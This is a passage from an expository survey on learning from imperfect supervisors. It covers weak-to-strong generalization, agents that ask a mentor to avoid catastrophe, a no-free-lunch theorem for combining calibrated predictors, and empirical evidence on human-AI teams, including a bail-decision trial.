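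Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider realizability a reasonable assumption for language models trained on very large text collections. The losses Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured are a reason to check the assumption each time, at least when training adjusts only the final layer. Yao and colleagues' version of the theorem, for a KL loss, also gains a term of order √A when the student cannot represent the truth.

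Yao and colleagues also prove, for classification, that the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. A student that agrees closely with its teacher therefore cannot be much more accurate, yet the student is trained to reduce that disagreement. In one of their experiments, the smallest GPT-2 model taught the largest, GPT-2-XL, to recognize which of two responses people had judged less harmful. The teacher was right 90.95 percent of the time. With longer training, GPT-2-XL's accuracy fell, eventually below the teacher's.

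*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) examines what determines the size of the gain in a simplified model, linear regression. It finds that a student copies the teacher's error in the directions the student has learned and strongly dampens it in the others. The teacher's blind spots limit how well the student can perform. For example, if a doctor always ignores a relevant symptom, the student can't learn from the doctor's labels that the symptom matters, even if it is capable of using it.

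*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks in which a wider, stronger student learns from a narrower, weaker teacher. In the most favourable case, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. For other target functions or stopping times, the gain is smaller or absent.

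If a student has the same hypothesis class as its teacher and receives unlimited labels, its misfit is zero, so the theorem guarantees it no gain. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies such students when the number of teacher-labelled examples is limited. Earlier work explained students' gains by a more expressive student, stronger regularization or early stopping, and the paper treats the number of labelled examples as a separate factor.

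The teachers in all these experiments are models, and people may make mistakes that are harder to filter out. A belief that someone can state in a sentence, such as "scores below 80 are harmless", is probably easy for a large model to represent. A student that learns from the lenient doctor would then learn the whole belief.

### Asking a mentor before acting

An agent that acts in the world may not get a chance to correct a mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that receives one input per round and either chooses an action or asks a mentor to choose for it. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm). The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own. The agent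 never observes the probabilities, so it can learn which actions are safe only from the mentor's choices.

The mentor's policy must be fixed, and the agent must know a class of policies that contains it. The theorem covers classes with finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the depth of the Littlestone trees described in the second section, and classes with finite VC dimension, provided the inputs are not too concentrated on a few values. It also assumes local generalization, which means that advice carries over to similar inputs. If x and x′ are a distance r apart, taking the mentor's action for x′ at input x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lr, for some constant L.

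Under these assumptions, if the class is learnable, there is an algorithm whose regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both approach zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an agent that asks in an ever smaller share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

The theorem doesn't assume that the mentor is safe, but its guarantee is informative only if the mentor has a reasonable chance of avoiding catastrophe through all the rounds. If the mentor runs a 0.01 percent risk of catastrophe in each round, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37 percent over 10,000 rounds and about 0.005 percent over 100,000. Regret cannot exceed this chance, so even a reckless agent has almost no regret over 100,000 rounds.

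The algorithm also has a guarantee that avoids this problem. It compares sums of probabilities instead of products, and it implies that the agent's total extra risk relative to the mentor, over all rounds, approaches zero, although the mentor's own risk remains.

The type of mistake also matters here. A mentor who always prescribes the same wrong treatment for a given condition can satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions, and the agent then learns to prescribe that treatment too. The theorem doesn't apply if the mentor sometimes prescribes the wrong treatment at random, because the mentor then has no fixed policy. In ordinary classification, a learner could average out such random mistakes.

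*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that also seek rewards and whose actions can permanently change their situation. The agent mostly follows an ordinary online learning algorithm and asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has seen. Its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and it asks less often over time. Progress can be slow, because the bound on total regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) when n numbers describe a situation. For n = 10, ignoring constants, the bound on average regret falls by only about half over the first million steps.

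Showing that an agent can outperform its mentor requires stronger assumptions. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible reward even though the mentor falls short of it. The result requires finitely many situations and a Bayesian agent with finitely many hypotheses about its environment. Such an agent also needs one of those hypotheses to be true or nearly true, which is the probabilistic form of realizability from the first section.

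## Can two fallible predictors be combined so that the result is never worse than either?

A fixed rule for combining two predictors can do worse than both, even if both give accurate probabilities, unless it in effect always follows the same one. A combination can be more accurate than both if it uses data on what happens when they disagree. In experiments from 2020 to 2023, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

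### Accurate probabilities, wrong decisions

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, of the patients to whom it gives a 40 percent chance of disease, 40 percent are ill. A human and a model achieve complementarity if they make fewer mistakes together than either makes alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this as a yes-or-no property of a team on a particular task and dataset, so a team may have it at one clinic but not at another.

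Suppose a calibrated doctor and a calibrated model each estimate every patient's chance of disease as either 74.3 or 40 percent. Working alone, each calls a patient ill if the estimate is above 50 percent. The table describes two clinics where they might work.

| Doctor's probability | Model's probability | North: share of patients | North: how many are ill | South: share of patients | South: how many are ill |
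|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74.3% | 74.3% | 40% | 100% | 30% | 57% |
| 74.3% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| 40% | 74.3% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | none | – | 30% | 0% |

At the North clinic, the doctor gives 70 of every 100 patients a 74.3 percent chance of being ill, and 52 of those 70 are ill. The doctor is right about those 52 and 18 of the other 30 patients, for an accuracy of 70 percent. The model's accuracy is also 70 percent.

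One way to combine the two predictors is to follow whichever is more confident. When they disagree, one gives a 74.3 percent chance of illness and the other gives 40 percent, so the first is followed because its figure is further from one half. Averaging the two gives 57.1 percent, which leads to the same decision. Both methods call every patient ill and are right only 64 percent of the time, because just 40 percent of the disputed patients are ill. Calling the disputed patients healthy instead raises accuracy to 76 percent.

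To find that rule, the clinic needs to know how many of the disputed patients are ill. The doctor's own record does not contain this number, because the 74.3 percent averages patients whom the model also rates at 74.3 percent, all of whom are ill, with patients whom it rates at 40 percent, most of whom are healthy. Joint data, which record both predictions and the true diagnosis for each patient, separate the two groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, 150 disputed patients with confirmed diagnoses are enough to choose the better label for the disputed group with 95 percent confidence.

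The rule learned at the North clinic doesn't transfer to the South clinic. The doctor and the model at the South clinic are again calibrated and give the same two probabilities, and each is right 67 percent of the time. But all the disputed patients there are ill, so following the more confident predictor gives the right answer 87 percent of the time, while the North rule does so only 47 percent.

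### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that every fixed rule has this problem. Their theorem concerns two or more calibrated agents and yes-or-no labels. A rule is any function that turns the agents' probabilities into a label, and it is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible situation. The theorem states that a reliable rule must follow one particular agent whenever all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. (If that agent's probability is exactly one half, the rule may choose either label but must always choose the same one.)

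The proof constructs a clinic where a given rule fails. Suppose the rule calls a patient ill when the doctor gives 74.3 percent and the model 40 percent, so that it overrules the model. Consider a clinic with 41 patients:

- 9 are healthy.
- 26 have a form of the disease that the doctor can't distinguish from health but the model always recognizes.
- 6 have a form that the model can't distinguish from health but the doctor always recognizes.

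The doctor gives the 9 healthy patients and the 26 ill patients the same probability of illness, 26/35, or 74.3 percent. The model gives the 9 healthy patients and the 6 ill patients the same probability, 6/15, or 40 percent. Both are calibrated. The rule answers "ill" for this pair of probabilities, which all 9 healthy patients have, so it makes at least 9 mistakes. The doctor also makes 9, by calling the healthy patients ill, while the model makes only 6, by calling the 6 ill patients healthy. The rule is therefore no better than the doctor and worse than the model.

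If the rule also overrules the doctor for some pair of probabilities, the same construction gives a clinic where the rule is worse than the doctor and no better than the model. For averaging, this clinic mirrors the first. If the two clinics merge, the doctor and the model each make 15 mistakes on 82 patients, and averaging makes at least 18. The only rules that avoid this problem are those that never overrule the doctor or never overrule the model.

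The construction fails if the doctor is certain. If a calibrated doctor gives a group of patients a 100 percent chance of disease, they all have it, so a rule can safely follow the doctor there. If the doctor gives 95 percent, a rule that follows the doctor still makes more mistakes than the model when the clinic has 171 patients with the first form of the disease instead of 26. Peng and colleagues conclude that a team can safely give one member the decision and let the other override only obvious errors.

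This exception requires an agent that is error-free on some of the cases. The selective classifier from the fourth section could be such an agent, but only if its class contained an error-free rule. Also, no finite test can establish that an agent is never wrong.

The theorem covers only deterministic rules. Tossing a coin to decide which agent to follow gives the average of the two agents' accuracies, which is never below the worse agent's accuracy or above the better agent's.

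The result also depends on measuring error by the number of wrong labels. If error is instead the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaging the agents' probabilities is never worse than the worst agent. At the North clinic, the average has a squared error of 0.188, compared with 0.206 for either the doctor or the model alone, even though it leads to more wrong decisions. Peng and colleagues leave open whether a fixed rule can achieve complementarity under other loss functions, and whether their theorem extends to more than two labels.

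Two conditions make combination work in other parts of the theory. One is independence. If three doctors are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 78.4 percent of the time. But a clinic can't assume that a doctor and a model err independently, because both may misread the same difficult X-rays. The other condition is learning from joint data, as in deferral training or in weighted voting when outcomes arrive over time.

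### What happens when people use AI advice

The theorem limits what a fixed rule can guarantee. It does not show how often combinations fail in practice, and people don't have to follow a fixed rule. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lets the final decision depend on anything about the case, not only on the two predictions, so the theorem does not apply to its framework. For example, a doctor who sees that an X-ray is blurred can discount the model's prediction for that patient.

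*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. This preregistered meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effects are in Hedges' g, which is roughly a difference in standard deviations.

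| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

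Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to these results, but whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered a great deal. In one set of experiments with the same interface and participant pool, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people alone with 55 percent, and people with AI advice with 69 percent. On bird photographs, the AI was also 73 percent accurate, but people alone reached 81 percent and people with AI advice 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

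Campagner and colleagues classify cases by whether the human, the AI and the final decision are right. If the team keeps every answer that the human and the AI share, its accuracy depends only on how it settles their disagreements. The team beats either member if it corrects more of that member's errors than it introduces by rejecting that member's correct answers. Assuming that people kept all shared answers when judging hotel reviews, they wrongly overruled the AI on 4 more reviews in every hundred than they corrected it on.

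This count also suggests why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose a person catches 60 percent of an AI's errors. If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the person makes about 16 corrections per hundred cases, and the team gains as long as the person wrongly overrules less than about 22 percent of the AI's correct answers. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the person makes only 3 corrections, and the limit falls to about 3 percent. Campagner and colleagues report a related effect in seven clinical case studies. They call it the dominance trap, in which people advised by an AI much more accurate than they are may stop correcting it.

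The meta-analysis has important limits. Effects varied greatly between experiments, and most used tasks and software designed for the study. In over 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance, and their average effect was positive but very uncertain (+0.22, interval −0.42 to 0.87). The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. Where AI has since become more accurate than people, the −0.54 is probably a better guide than the overall average.

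### A randomized trial in a courtroom

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested advice on real bail decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and eight or so facts about criminal history, produces a recommendation for one of these options. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score and recommendation, and analysed 1,891 first arrests.

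The researchers counted bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a new crime after release on a signature. They could not observe this for people who received bail. But randomization makes the share of arrested people who would commit no new crime the same with and without the score, apart from chance. If the judge releases fewer of these people on a signature when the score is available, unnecessary bail must have risen by the same amount. The researchers can therefore measure the change in the judge's error rate without knowing the rate itself.

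The score made no statistically significant difference to the judge's errors, but it did have some influence. In the counts from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, the judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without seeing it and in 24.5 percent after seeing it. The share of people who received bail hardly changed, at 25.2 and 25.6 percent respectively. The score may have improved some decisions and worsened roughly as many others.

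Following the score in every case would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's own decisions. The score alone was never clearly better, whether unnecessary bail was given a hundredth or a hundred times the weight of releasing someone who commits a new crime, or any weight tested in between. Llama 3, a language model that received the same information as the score, also made harsher recommendations than the judge's decisions. The meta-analysis found gains on average where the human was better alone, but this trial shows that a better human does not guarantee a gain.

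Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these findings as an illustration of their method, because they had data for only about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial. The score is also a simple formula, so the trial provides little evidence about how judges would use a more accurate model.

### When the human and the AI share their errors

If a human and an AI make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) claims that above a critical correlation between their errors, no way of combining them does better than both. Low correlation doesn't guarantee that a combination will do better. At the North clinic, the doctor and the model are never wrong about the same patient, yet following whichever is more confident about each patient is worse than always following the doctor or always following the model.

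Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI whose quality is uncertain. In their basic model, the person and the AI each give a numerical forecast, errors follow a normal distribution, and the loss is squared error. The person can easily compare many of the AI's forecasts with their own, but doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. If the person knew this, the AI would help whenever it added any information.

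Without that knowledge, the person needs some assurance about the errors. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, γ the highest possible covariance between the two forecasters' errors, and v the share of the variance in the person's forecast that is error. A rule that gives the AI some positive weight and is guaranteed to improve on the person alone exists exactly when

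γ < δv.

The condition always holds if the AI has some positive relation to the truth and the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The person can then subtract from the AI's forecast the part that their own forecast already predicts, and add a small multiple of the remainder to their own forecast. If the errors are positively correlated, the AI has to be better or the person worse for the condition to hold. With δ = 0.5 and v = 0.4, the shared error γ must be below 0.2. With the same δ and a more accurate person (v = 0.1), γ must be below 0.05.

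Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social science benchmarks. Telling a model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. On such tasks, a person without data on the model's accuracy may have no guaranteed way to benefit from its forecasts.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of people who misuse some of the advice they receive. If the human and the AI have mostly different information, even a weak AI can produce complementarity. As their information overlaps more, the range of AI capability in which the team is best shrinks from both ends, because the AI must be more capable before it helps and using the AI alone becomes better at a lower level of capability.

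### When their confidence is aligned

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly a person could learn from repeated experience to use AI advice well. In its model, the person has one of a few levels of confidence that the answer is yes, sees the AI's confidence, decides, and then learns the correct answer. Human and AI confidence are perfectly aligned if the true probability of "yes" never falls when one of them rises and the other does not fall.

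The predictions at the North clinic are aligned. At the South clinic they are not, because among patients the doctor rates at 74.3 percent, all are ill when the model gives 40 percent, but only 57 percent are ill when it gives 74.3 percent. Alignment limits what the person has to learn, but it leaves open whether most patients in the disputed cases are ill.

Without alignment, the person may have to learn the best decision separately for every combination of human and AI confidence. With h levels of human confidence, b levels of AI confidence and T decisions, the total loss compared with the best policy is at least of order √(hbT) in the worst case. With alignment, the best policy at each human level is a cutoff on the AI's confidence, so the person only has to learn h cutoffs, and the loss is at most of order √(hT ln T), however many levels the AI uses. Alignment therefore ensures that a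 simple class contains the optimal policy, which is the weaker form of realizability from the first section.

Ignoring constants, these expressions give 2,000 and about 610 for 4 human levels, 100 AI levels and 10,000 decisions. With only 13 AI levels, the first falls to about 720, so the advantage is much smaller.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea on recorded data from two studies. In the first, 703 participants predicted the outcome of a card game with AI advice, in four groups with different degrees of alignment. In the second, 471 people made 15,063 predictions on four tasks, including recognizing sarcasm and guessing which city a photograph shows. Alignment was imperfect throughout, but in all four groups of the first study and three of the four tasks in the second, algorithms that looked for cutoffs incurred less loss while learning than one that treated every combination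 separately. The exception was predicting people's incomes, where the chance of "yes" did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

The learners in these tests were algorithms, so the experiments don't show that people would learn faster too. The theory also requires feedback on the correct answer after every decision. The judge in Dane County doesn't get this feedback, because nobody finds out what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it.
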